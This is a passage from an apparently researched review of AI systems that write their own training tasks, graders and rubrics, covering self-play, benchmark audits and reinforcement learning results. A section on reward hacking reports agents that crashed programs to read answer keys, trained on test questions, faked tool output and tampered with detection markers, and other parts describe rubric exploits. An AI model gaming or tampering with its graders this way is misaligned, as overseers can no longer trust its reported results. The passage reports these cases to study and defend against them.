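| GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 49.7% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.7% | 23.2% | No |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.7% | 21.7% | No |
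| Qwen 3.7 Max | 74.4% | 58.6% | No |

The drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are partly a result of selection, since the system kept only problems on which those two models did worse. The other models' scores are better evidence, and they fell too, though Qwen 3.7 Max's fell by only 16 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed many problems that it had written itself, so a model can write tasks that it can't reliably solve. LiveCodeBench-Plus, a new benchmark made from these problems, still needed people to review each new problem for correctness and quality. GPT-5.5 had the highest score on it, 62.6%, though OpenAI has since released stronger models.

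A second experiment tested whether such problems can teach the model that wrote them. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, rewrite older LiveCodeBench problems that it had solved in five attempts out of five, and which therefore had almost nothing left to teach it. A rewritten problem had to lower the model's success rate without reducing it to zero. From 404 originals the model made 586 new problems. The researchers then trained it on the full set of 880 older problems, on the 586 new ones, or on both, and tested it on problems kept out of training:

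| Held-out test | Before training | Older problems | New problems | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 Hard (80 problems) | 40.0% | 45.1% | 47.6% | 48.7% |
| LiveCodeBench-Pro Easy (96 problems) | 64.6% | 70.8% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| Problems written by Gemini 3 Flash (35) | 30.5% | 33.7% | 38.2% | 37.3% |

Training on the new problems raised scores more than training on the older ones on all three tests, although there were fewer new problems. The advantage was small, equivalent to solving one to three more problems on each test. The figures are averages of two training runs, taken from the point in training that scored best on the test, which makes all the gains look somewhat larger. The experiment stopped after one round, so the improved model never wrote problems of its own.

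### Bugs in real software

Competition problems are short and self-contained, while most software work happens inside large programs that other people wrote. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model with 32 billion weights practise on real software projects. The model received the code and everything needed to run it, but no bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

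The proposer explores a project, works out how to test it, damages the code, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. The solver gets the damaged project and the missing tests, which show what the code should do. A program deletes the project's history beforehand so the solver cannot look up the undamaged code. Before scoring, it restores the original test files so the solver cannot pass by editing them. If a repair fails, the resulting code can become a new task, with bugs like those programmers introduce while trying to fix others.

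The proposer's reward comes from Absolute Zero. The proposer gets −1 for a bug that fails the automatic checks, −0.8 for one that the solver always or never repairs, and 1 − 1.8*s* for any other, where *s* is the solver's success rate. For valid bugs, this is the earlier formula on a different scale, so it favours the same success rate, which Wei and colleagues estimate at around 20%.

The trained model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also stayed ahead of a model trained on the same projects with human-written problem descriptions and tests. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did, so practice on artificial bugs carried over to real ones.

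How much the solver learned depended on the instructions given to the proposer. When Wei and colleagues just asked for bugs, the proposer made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least. Asking the proposer to remove large pieces of code worked better. Alternating this with a request to undo past changes from the project's history worked best, probably because those bugs were more realistic and varied. The reward alone did not lead the proposer to good bugs, so people had to describe what a good bug looked like.

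### What the difficulty reward adds

The evidence is mixed on whether rewarding a proposer for setting the right difficulty helps much. When Wei and colleagues dropped the solver's success rate from the reward and checked only that each bug was valid, the results were almost as good. In Absolute Zero, the general seven-billion-parameter model gained 7.0 points with a trained proposer and 5.6 with an untrained one. R-Zero gives the strongest evidence for training the proposer, which added 3.7 points in the first round for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger.

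Wei and colleagues suggest that the solver's success rate is too noisy and carries too little information. If the solver repairs a bug 25% of the time, the rate measured over eight attempts will often be anywhere from 10% to 40%. Even an exact rate would not show the proposer what made the bug hard.

Filtering out unsuitable tasks may be a simpler way to control difficulty. When Huang, Yu and colleagues stopped removing questions on which the solver's answers agreed too much or too little, R-Zero's average score fell by 1.7 points in mathematics and 4.5 on general questions. Writing new tasks as the model changes also appears to help. Wei and colleagues trained a solver on stored valid bugs from earlier self-play, and it did worse than one that practised on new bugs while also learning to write them. Some proposers still respond to the reward as intended. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes a proposer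 that writes search questions and moves to ones with more steps as the solver masters the simple ones.

### Too many similar tasks

A proposer can keep the success rate at the ideal level without teaching the solver anything new. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication. Whenever the solver improves, the proposer adds a few digits, which keeps the solver failing at the desired rate. The solver can never learn to multiply numbers of every length, so progress stops while the proposer still receives its full reward. A proposer of software tasks could do the same by hiding one type of bug more and more thoroughly. Chen and colleagues call this loss of variety diversity collapse and list it among the characteristic failures of self-improvement.

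The simplest remedy is a penalty for repetition. R-Zero groups similarly worded questions and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward, so a question whose group makes up a fifth of the batch loses 0.2. Without the penalty, the smaller model's average mathematics score fell from 49.07 to 45.76. But wording is a crude measure of repetition, because two questions that need the same method can use quite different words.

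Absolute Zero shows the proposer some of its past tasks and asks for something different. Replacing these examples with a fixed instruction lowered mathematics scores by about five points, a far larger drop than leaving the proposer untrained caused. BenchEvolver records which changes have worked on other problems and accepts the same kind of change again only if it produces a larger increase in difficulty. Without any memory of earlier attempts, it produced accepted problems from 37 of the 65 originals, down from 45. Six expert competitive programmers reviewed a larger sample of its problems and counted 30 categories of algorithms and data structures, compared with 19 in the originals. The researchers still warn that narrow selection over many rounds could make a model overfit to a few recurring failures.

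### Tasks that are hard because they are unclear

A low success rate can also mean that the task is ambiguous. If a mathematics question has two possible readings and the solver's answers split evenly between them, R-Zero's proposer receives the highest possible reward. Questions with widely scattered answers are often ambiguous or impossible, and R-Zero filters them out, but it keeps questions with an even split between two answers.

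A proposer that writes its own tests could exploit this deliberately. In a theoretical analysis, Wei and colleagues describe a test that passes at random, with whatever probability maximizes the proposer's reward. No repair would improve the solver's chances of passing, so the solver would learn nothing. Requiring the test to give the same result each time would not be enough, because the result could depend on a scrambled version of the solution's text. They doubt that a proposer unaware of its situation would discover this strategy, but they recommend limiting how far training can move it from its original instructions.

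BenchEvolver looks for unclear tasks by having a model write a second solution from the problem statement alone. If the two solutions disagree, either the statement or one of the solutions is wrong. The system also rejects problems with misleading input formats, missing constraints or unnatural special cases. It can repair a problem a limited number of times before discarding it.

### Difficulty that does not match real work

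Tasks can be clear, varied and at the right level and still prepare a model poorly for real work. Wei and colleagues compare a model that practises only on programs it wrote itself to a person alone with a Python interpreter. That person could learn every detail of the language, but not what large programs contain or how people organise them. Even tasks from real projects can be unnatural. A large missing piece of code is an unusual kind of bug, which is one reason Wei and colleagues added bugs from failed repairs and from the projects' histories.

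They recommend anchoring the proposer in large and varied real material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) does this by showing the proposer between zero and five examples from an outside collection each time it writes a question. The proposer can explore freely when it sees no examples, and its questions stay closer to the collection when it sees several. The solver then trains on the questions about which it is moderately uncertain.

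Wei and colleagues also advise against using self-play to improve how a model communicates, unless the model keeps training on current human language. Two copies of a model could develop an efficient language that people would not understand. Software bugs avoid this problem because the tests describe the task in code. But the bugs are useful because they are in real projects, so the proposer still draws on years of human work.

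## How tasks, answers and graders are checked

A score on a self-made task is informative only if the task is well posed, the reference answer is right and the grader rewards what its maker intended. Any of the three can fail on its own. In the bug example, the description might leave out something the tests require, so that even an expert would have to guess. The engineers might have based the tests on a faulty repair, so that a correct one fails. Or the tests might check so little that a model can pass by hiding the error message. If the loop doesn't detect these flaws, training on the tasks will teach the model to guess, repeat the error or take the shortcut.

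### From proofs to a model's own confidence

The table below ranks checking signals from most to least reliable, following Chen and colleagues. They describe rubrics, lists of points an answer should contain or avoid, as a middle ground between proof checkers and a judge's free opinion. A judge usually applies the rubric, so rubrics appear in the table just above judges that work without one.

| Signal | What acceptance shows | How it can mislead |
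|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | The formal statement may not express what its author meant |
| Running code | The program passed these tests | The tests may miss errors or demand irrelevant details |
| Rubric applied by a judge | The judge found the listed points | The list may be incomplete, or the judge may read it loosely |
| Judge without a rubric | A model thought the answer was good | The judge may not know better, and may favour long answers or its own |
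| The model's confidence, or agreement among its answers | The model is consistent | It can be consistently wrong |

The reliable signals apply to few tasks. For example, a proof checker can't check a hospital discharge letter. A model's stated confidence is available for any task, but it is less reliable.

Chen and colleagues also claim that self-improvement has been strongest where the signal ranks highest, though they call this a "qualitative pattern" and say nobody has measured it as a law. Their best examples are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which evolve programs and score every candidate automatically. These systems found new mathematical constructions and faster routines for Google's AI infrastructure. At the other end of the ranking, in the Mirror Loop study, models from three companies criticised their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of change per round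 fell by 55%, and a single outside check in the third round raised it again.

The self-play systems described earlier fit the pattern only loosely. R-Zero improved its models even though its signal, agreement among the solver's own answers, ranks near the bottom. Absolute Zero, which could run code, gained more, but it started from different models, so the difference may have other causes. Improvement is also easiest to demonstrate in fields with good checkers, so weak results elsewhere may partly reflect weak measurement. The ranking is a sound guide to which signals to trust, but there is less evidence that it explains how far a system can improve.

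### What a small error rate does on hard tasks

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the solver succeeds half the time, 2,000 attempts include 1,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones. The grader accepts 950 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted answers are right. If the solver succeeds only 5% of the time, 2,000 attempts include 100 right answers and 1,900 wrong ones. The grader accepts 95 of each, so only half of the accepted answers are right.

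In general, if the solver succeeds with probability *p*, and the grader accepts right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{ap}{ap + b(1-p)}$$

With the same grader, 83% of accepted answers are right at a success rate of 20%, and 16% are right at a success rate of 1%. For that share to return to 95% at a success rate of 5%, the grader could accept only about 0.26% of wrong answers, roughly a twentieth of its original rate. Accepting every right answer would raise the share only from 50% to 51%.

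Harder tasks need more accurate graders because, when fewer answers are correct, a grader's mistakes make up a larger share of the answers it accepts. But grading often becomes less accurate as tasks get harder, as happened with R-Zero's self-generated answers. Proposers that aim for a success rate of 20% to 50% limit the first problem by avoiding tasks that are rarely solved, but they can't prevent the grader from making more errors as difficulty increases.

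These errors do less damage when they are random. If the grader accepted a random 5% of wrong answers, right answers would still score higher on average, so reinforcement learning would still improve the solver, but more slowly. Real graders, however, tend to make the same mistake repeatedly. If the 5% of wrong answers that the grader accepts all used one shortcut, such as hiding the error message, a solver that succeeded on 5% of its attempts would be rewarded about as often for the shortcut as for real repairs, and training would strengthen both.

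### Errors in tests that people made

People make these mistakes too, even in tests that many laboratories have relied on. In 2026 OpenAI audited two widely used sets of software problems, and Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Each counted something different:

| Test | What reviewers examined | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | Serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 |
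| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 public problems, flagged by an automatic filter | 200 broken according to agents and a researcher, 249 according to engineers |
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | 135 corrected and 12 removed, together 42% |

The figure for SWE-bench Verified applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI audited, according to the company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). They amount to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. Three experts had independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

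In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One test imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. For example, one original repair had fixed three bugs, and the task described only one but tested all three.

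Models sometimes passed such tests because the solutions were in their training data, so a higher score can reflect memory rather than better programming. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled release notes that named the parameter the hidden tests required.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its problems are broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the problems are sound, models must have passed some of the broken ones. They could have done so by submitting incomplete repairs that tests with low coverage didn't catch, or by copying solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular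 AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

The two reviews of SWE-bench Pro disagreed most about low coverage. Engineers named it as the most common issue for 9.4% of all problems, and the agents for 4.1%. This is the flaw that a model in training would be most likely to exploit, and the one the agents were worst at detecting.

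Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch believed most of these errors were real. The corrected version followed a month later, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

Flaws are especially common among the problems that a strong model fails. If 10 of 100 tasks are impossible as written and a model solves 90% of the others, it fails the 10 broken tasks and nine sound ones, so more than half of its failures are unrelated to its ability. For a weaker model that solves half of the sound tasks, the share would be 18%. A loop that looks for tasks its model cannot do will therefore collect a larger share of broken ones as the model improves. Discarding every task that the model never solves would remove these, but it would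 also remove the sound tasks that are furthest beyond the model's ability.

### Cheating a rubric before training on it

All these tests at least had a right answer. A letter to a patient or a market analysis has many good versions, and a model that writes such a task must also write the rubric for grading it. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, found that nearly 99% of the rubrics written this way were open to cheating. An answer could name every expected topic, leave out the substance and still score well. Their method, published in October, has a model try to cheat before any training takes place:

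1. A proposer writes a clinician's request, looks up relevant passages in medical reference works and writes a rubric. Each point on it carries a positive or negative weight.
2. An adversary reads the rubric and writes an answer that satisfies as much of it as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
3. A judge scores both answers. The rubric passes if the honest answer leads by at least 0.20, on a scale where meeting every positive point earns 1.
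4. If the rubric fails, the model rewrites the task and the rubric to favour the honest answer. It adopts the new version only if a fresh attack does less well against it.
5. After at most two rounds of repair, the solver trains on the task, even if the adversary can still win.
6. Another model studies the successful attacks and changes the proposer's instructions for future tasks.

One task concerned an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat, several falls and a previous bleed. The original rubric gave full credit to answers that underestimated the patient's risk of stroke or recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without good reason. The repaired rubric checked both points, and this stricter grading lowered the solver's score on the task from 0.94 to 0.48.

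The main test was HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians. For a solver with nine billion weights, the scores were:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Self-made tasks and rubrics, with fixed instructions | 0.424 |
| Tasks and rubrics that evolve during training, without an adversary | 0.506 |
| The same, with the adversary | 0.533 |

The adversary accounts for the last 2.7 points of a 10.9-point gain. In this setting, the solver could search the web and a medical database, while a stronger GPT model filled the other roles and graded the answers. Dai and colleagues also ran a version in which a frozen copy of the small model filled every role except solver. The full method beat training with fixed instructions by 10.3 points there, but they did not run that version without the adversary, so the adversary's contribution to it is unknown. When the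 benchmark's official judge, GPT-5.4, regraded the same answers, the gain was 12.3 points, so the solver had not just learned to score well with a weak judge.

Most of the improvement came from writing tasks. With the small solver and the GPT judge, writing scores rose from 0.199 to 0.590, while consultation and research scores each rose by half a point. Dai and colleagues explain that a discharge summary has a fixed form, and an unrepaired rubric tends to reward the form alone. In the version where the small model did everything, research scores fell from 0.540 to 0.491.

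The repairs also left most rubrics open to attack. The useless answer's average lead over an honest one fell from 0.43 to 0.01, so a typical repaired rubric still scored the two about equally. When a rubric was patched during training, the adversary found another exploit in 247 of 293 cases. Training may have worked anyway because the solver was not trying to give useless answers, and a rubric that an adversary can exploit may still rank ordinary attempts fairly well.

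Dai and colleagues collected 12,147 cases in which the solver's highest-scoring answer seemed worse than a lower-scoring one, and had a language model classify them:

- **Missing penalties (33%).** The answer contained errors that the rubric did not penalise. One business report treated an entire market as the firm's own revenue and scored 0.68, against 0.32 for the better report.
- **Loose wording (29%).** A passing mention was enough to satisfy a point, or the judge refused credit for the right content in different words.
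- **False alarms (17%).** The supposedly honest answer was no better, so the rubric was not at fault.
- **Wrong answer key (14%).** The rubric required something false or outdated, or insisted on one of several reasonable choices.
- **Invented evidence (6%).** One rubric asked for named studies on a question that no trial had addressed. An answer with made-up studies scored 0.69, and one that admitted there were none scored 0.14.

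Rubrics that left out necessary content made up only about 1%. In the run on finance and law, false alarms rose from 19% of cases in the first half of training to 30% in the second. As the easier flaws disappeared, a larger share of the remaining cases came from mistakes in the comparison meant to find them. A loop that keeps repairing rubrics at that point will start to change correct ones.

### Reward hacking under sustained training

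Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so the grader's mistakes matter more as training continues. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on learned reward models in which true quality rose and then fell as training pushed the measured score higher. At first, the easiest way to score higher is to do the task better. Once the model does the task about as well as it can, most of the remaining gains come from exploiting the grader's mistakes.

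A more capable system can also exploit or tamper with the software around the grader. An essay, *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collects several cases from other researchers' papers. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, which asks agents to build other agents, one built a program that crashed on purpose because the error messages contained the answer key. In PostTrainBench, agents told to train a model trained it on the test questions or downloaded one that somebody else had trained. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, faked the output of tools and tampered with the markers used to detect this. According to the essay, stronger models do such things more often and more subtly.

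The essay concludes that the improving system must never be able to edit its grader, which should be frozen and kept on separate infrastructure. The effort this takes is small compared with the damage it prevents. Wei and colleagues took a similar precaution when they restored the original test files before scoring. The system must also be unable to see the answer key, including through error messages, because the crashing program got the answers by reading them, without changing anything.

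Isolating a grader doesn't correct its errors, including any misconceptions it shares with the solver, which are likely when both are copies of one model. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which models rewarded their own answers according to confidence, and so reinforced the mistakes they were most confident about. This happens without any cheating, and an isolated, frozen copy of the model would make the same judgments.

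### When the grader has to change

A grader that never changes also limits a loop. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rewrite the code around a fixed model. In long runs, the surviving agents all ended up with about the same score on a fixed evaluation, so it no longer helped tell them apart. But if the evaluation can change freely, a higher score might mean only that the standard has dropped.

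Their system, developed mainly at the University of Cambridge, changes its evaluator only at set points. Between these, a frozen evaluator scores every agent while the search develops possible replacements. At each changeover, the candidates grade a fixed set of examples for which people or tests have already supplied the right verdicts. A replacement has to beat the current evaluator on a cautious estimate of accuracy,

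$$\text{BB}_\epsilon = \text{Quantile}_\epsilon\left[\text{Beta}(1 + S,\; 1 + F)\right]$$

where *S* and *F* are the numbers of right and wrong verdicts. With *ε* at 5%, an evaluator that was right on 8 of 10 examples gets about 0.53, and one that was right on 75 of 100 gets about 0.67, since the larger sample leaves less room for luck. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. When the researchers kept the old scores, new evaluators barely affected which agents the search preferred.

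The clearest gain came in programming, where tests already existed. During the search on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, an AI reviewer graded the code in addition to the tests. The best agent from this search passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with fixed evaluation. Both agents used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The final scores came from held-out tests, so the reviewer could not have inflated the result.

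Results on writing scientific papers look more impressive but rest on weaker evidence. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best evolved writer, compared with 21.8% for the fixed-evaluator baseline. Finding that writer took about five times as much computing as the baseline. With a similar amount of computing to the baseline, the acceptance rate was 38.8%. The reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 5% of the best writer's papers and another 86%, and no human reviewed any of them. The acceptance rate rose with all four reviewers, which suggests a real change in the papers, but their disagreement makes it weak evidence that the papers were good.

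On olympiad proofs, the best evolved system had the highest average mark, 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-built pipeline. But the hand-built pipeline produced complete proofs more often (55.0% against 48.3%), and the two averages were practically equal without the project's own grader on the panel.

Changing the evaluator corrected one known bias. A fixed AI reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues gave later reviewers credit for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted, and the search found a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates. This reviewer agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, somewhat less often than the fixed reviewer.

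In a separate account of the project, Iacob and colleagues argue that the fixed examples have to stay because nothing else keeps the evaluator from drifting. They acknowledge that an evaluator chosen for its accuracy on those examples can improve only in ways the examples can measure.

### Work that has no quick check

The optimistic view is that AI can extend good checking to work of this kind because finding a fault often takes less skill than doing the work. The benchmark audits support this view. An AI-assisted review pointed to errors in FrontierMath that expert mathematicians had missed, and OpenAI says that flaws in tests are easier to find now that models can inspect code and failed attempts at scale. Training on model-written rubrics also improved results in other fields. A 27-billion-weight solver that Dai and colleagues trained on medical tasks rose from 0.189 to 0.255 on difficult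 finance and law tasks, a gain of 6.6 points, while training with fixed instructions added only 1.2 points. Experts in finance and law wrote the rubrics for this test, so the solver had learned something they valued, even though a model did the marking.

People supplied the standard in all of these cases. Mathematicians reviewed the flagged problems, physicians and lawyers wrote the final rubrics, and human verdicts determined which evaluators could take over. Without this work, nobody could have told a better grader from a more lenient one. On present evidence, AI can usefully apply a limited amount of expert judgment to many more tasks, but none of these experiments shows that it can do without that judgment.

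The gap is widest in research, where it may take months to learn whether an idea is valuable. For SoundnessBench, Chen and colleagues asked twelve leading models to assess 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. The models were consistently too optimistic compared with the human reviewers, and the researchers concluded that they were not yet reliable enough to screen proposals alone. A loop that used these models to choose its own experiments would face the unfavourable case in the grader calculation, because most research ideas fail and a lenient judge would pass many of the failures.

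Better models may overcome this optimism, and a record of past proposals with known outcomes would help train them. The choice of questions is harder to check. Chen and colleagues point out that a loop can have an accurate grader, varied tasks and steady progress on a question that is no longer worth answering. Its scores would stay the same, because none of them measures whether the question is worth answering.

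## What training on self-made tasks achieves, and where it stalls

Once a loop has reliable tasks, it trains the successor on them. If no stronger model demonstrates the answers, the successor can learn only from its predecessor's attempts and from the grader. This training has produced real gains in published experiments, but several of the loops levelled off after a few rounds.

### How a checked attempt changes the weights

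Suppose the bug-fixing model makes eight attempts at one repair and only one passes the tests. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the successful attempt and adjusts the weights to make each of its steps more likely. It discards the seven failures. Reinforcement learning uses all eight. GRPO, the algorithm that compares attempts within a group, gives attempt *j* the weight

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

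where *r<sub>j</sub>* is the attempt's score, *r̄* is the group's average, *σ<sub>r</sub>* is the standard deviation of the scores and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The success gets a weight of about 2.6, which makes its steps more likely, and each failure gets about −0.4.

Neither method needs a better model, because the new information comes from the grader. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. For example, a program can test a bug fix in seconds even if it can't write one. Repeated attempts also turn up rare correct answers: a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Training on that success can make the answer common, so the next version no longer needs hundreds of attempts.

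Checking an answer is much easier than producing one for code with good tests, but only slightly easier for a research proposal. Sometimes the model can do the checking itself. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a method called Self-Verified Distillation, in which a model improved at mathematics, science and coding by training on solutions it had judged correct. They also cite evidence that a model can carry out some procedures step by step that it cannot learn from examples.

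### A loop that diagnoses its own failures

*ClawLoop* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) combines most of the steps described so far. Researchers at the Chinese company Meituan and Peking University built it to train agents that work with files and a command line. Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, wrote the tasks, attempted them, trained on the results and diagnosed its remaining failures.

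The model writes a program that generates the files for a task and computes the answer, so the answer key does not depend on the model's judgment. A typical task requires combining a list of orders with a product table and producing several reports. The loop can make a task harder by spreading information over more files or by leaving out fields and making units inconsistent. The model then attempts each task eight times, and the loop keeps the tasks that the model solves between one and five times. The model is trained first by fine-tuning on its successful attempts and then by GRPO.

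Some of the surviving tasks are kept out of training and used for diagnosis. For each failure on these tasks, the updated model writes down where the attempt went wrong, why, and what ability it lacked. The loop groups these summaries by cause and passes the most common patterns to the task-writing step. In one pattern, the agent changed a file but did not update the other files that depended on it. Diagnosis also relies on checking being easier than producing, since explaining a recorded failure is easier than solving the task.

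Yang, Hao and colleagues ran three rounds of 1,024 new tasks each. They compared ClawLoop with ClawGym, a method that makes one set of tasks and demonstrations using outside models they describe as stronger, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.1. They also trained two smaller models on ClawLoop's tasks:

| Model | Training | SkillsBench | Claw-Eval-Live | ClawGym-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights | None | 46.3 | 69.3 | 67.6 |
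| | ClawGym | 52.6 | 74.6 | 61.9 |
| | ClawLoop | 57.2 | 76.9 | 68.4 |
| 9 billion weights | None | 6.4 | 58.3 | 32.0 |
| | ClawGym | 6.7 | 64.3 | 35.3 |
| | ClawLoop | 10.8 | 71.7 | 43.6 |
| 4 billion weights | None | 5.8 | 32.4 | 33.0 |
| | ClawGym | 6.2 | 36.8 | 34.6 |
| | ClawLoop | 8.4 | 48.0 | 44.1 |

The large model gained 10.9 points on SkillsBench, a set of 86 professional tasks not tied to ClawLoop's software, and 7.6 on Claw-Eval-Live. It gained only 0.8 points on ClawGym-Bench, on 200 tasks, though Yang, Hao and colleagues call that gain comparable.

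The training method may explain part of the smaller models' apparent win over stronger teachers, because the ClawGym versions learned by fine-tuning and the ClawLoop versions by reinforcement learning. The smaller models also practised on tasks that a much larger model had written around its own weaknesses, so their gains were not self-improvement.

It is also unclear how much the diagnosis contributed. Yang, Hao and colleagues tested the loop with each of its two task-writing methods removed and with different difficulty levels, but they report no test without the diagnosis. A loop that only kept its tasks at the right difficulty might have done nearly as well.

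The loop did not reliably produce tasks at that level. In the first round, 66% of the new tasks were usable. The loop then raised the difficulty too sharply, and the usable share fell to 46% in the second round before recovering to 55% in the third. Yang, Hao and colleagues think this imprecise control limits the loop more than the number of rounds does. The loop also needs a lot of computing. One round took about 74 hours on 32 graphics processors. Writing and testing the tasks used 63% of the computing, training used 36%, and diagnosis used about 1%.

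### Building hard answers from easy ones

ClawLoop discards every task that the model fails eight times out of eight, so the model can't learn directly from problems far beyond its ability. *Compositional Self-Improvement*, from Princeton University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tests a way for a model to learn from some of these problems. The model solves the parts of a hard problem separately, and a rule combines the answers into a label for the whole problem. The model then trains to solve the whole problem in one go.

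In one experiment, a small model learned to find its way through a single room. The researchers connected rooms with corridors, had the model solve each room, joined the routes, and then trained it on the joined routes. Each round added a room, and after 12 rounds the model solved an average of 81% of mazes with 2 to 13 rooms. Training instead on the model's direct answers to whole mazes brought little or no improvement.

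Let *ε* be the probability that the model gets at least one part wrong, and *ξ* the probability that the joining rule gives a wrong answer even when every part is right. The share of wrong labels, *ρ*, then satisfies

$$\rho \le \epsilon + \xi$$

Composed labels are therefore more accurate than direct ones whenever *ε* + *ξ* is smaller than the model's error rate on whole problems. For example, if the rule is sound and the model gets each of a problem's four parts wrong 5% of the time, at most 20% of the composed labels are wrong. That is a large improvement if the model fails 90% of such problems when attempting them directly.

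The method can fail in three ways:

- **Unreliable parts.** The 81% came from a starting model that solved 99.4% of single rooms. One that solved 79.9% of single rooms ended at 19% on the larger mazes.
- **A faulty rule.** The rule for long additions splits the numbers into blocks and joins the sums. For 1160 + 2245 it joins 33 and 105 to get 33105, when the answer is 3405. With such labels in the training data, accuracy rose at first and then fell. When the researchers filtered them out, improvement continued.
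- **Missing patterns.** In another task, the model finds the longest run of one symbol in a string. The rule joins two strings and takes the longer of their two runs, so it misses any longer run that crosses the join. Filtering removes the wrong labels but leaves no examples of these runs. When the crossing run was three symbols longer than either part's, accuracy was close to zero.

The last failure shows why more accurate labels are not enough. Even if every label left after filtering were correct, the model would have nothing to learn the missing pattern from. The filter for additions also removed every sum with a carry between blocks, yet the model could still solve such sums, probably because it had seen carries inside blocks. Success on the missing examples depends on whether the remaining ones contain something that generalises to them.

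The same problem appeared with command-line programs. The model had learned 119 commands individually, but 30 of them never appeared in the combined programs it trained on. After three rounds, it solved 88% of programs made from the other 89 commands, 73% of those that included one of the 30, and 46% of those made entirely from the 30.

Composed labels can also help reinforcement learning get started. On chains of five text operations, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone never produced a correct answer, so there was nothing to reward. After brief fine-tuning on composed labels, the model improved steadily with reinforcement learning. Only 77% of the labels were right, but training on them made correct answers common enough for the grader to reward. In all these experiments, however, people decided how to divide the problems and combine the answers.

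### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If training only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, a loop without a teacher will eventually run out of material. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this was true of the methods then in use. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* per attempt, the chance is

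$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

This measures reliability at *k* = 1, but at *k* = 256 it is closer to measuring what the model can do at all, given enough attempts and a way to recognise a right answer.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when given one attempt per problem but fell behind when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a model is unlikely to pass every test by guessing.

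Both measures can be right. Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. They also found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem they tested, which suggests that a stronger model can teach reasoning that practice alone does not.

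Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that the total number of solvable problems can fall even when some problems become newly solvable. They tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. The newly solvable problems may not have been impossible before, however, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average would still fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

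Their experiment with selective training is stronger evidence. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is practically certain to solve it in 256, so more practice on that problem cannot raise pass@256. They therefore trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, making its wrong answers less likely, and its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Standard training mostly lowered pass@256. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the data, the average success rate for a single attempt on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

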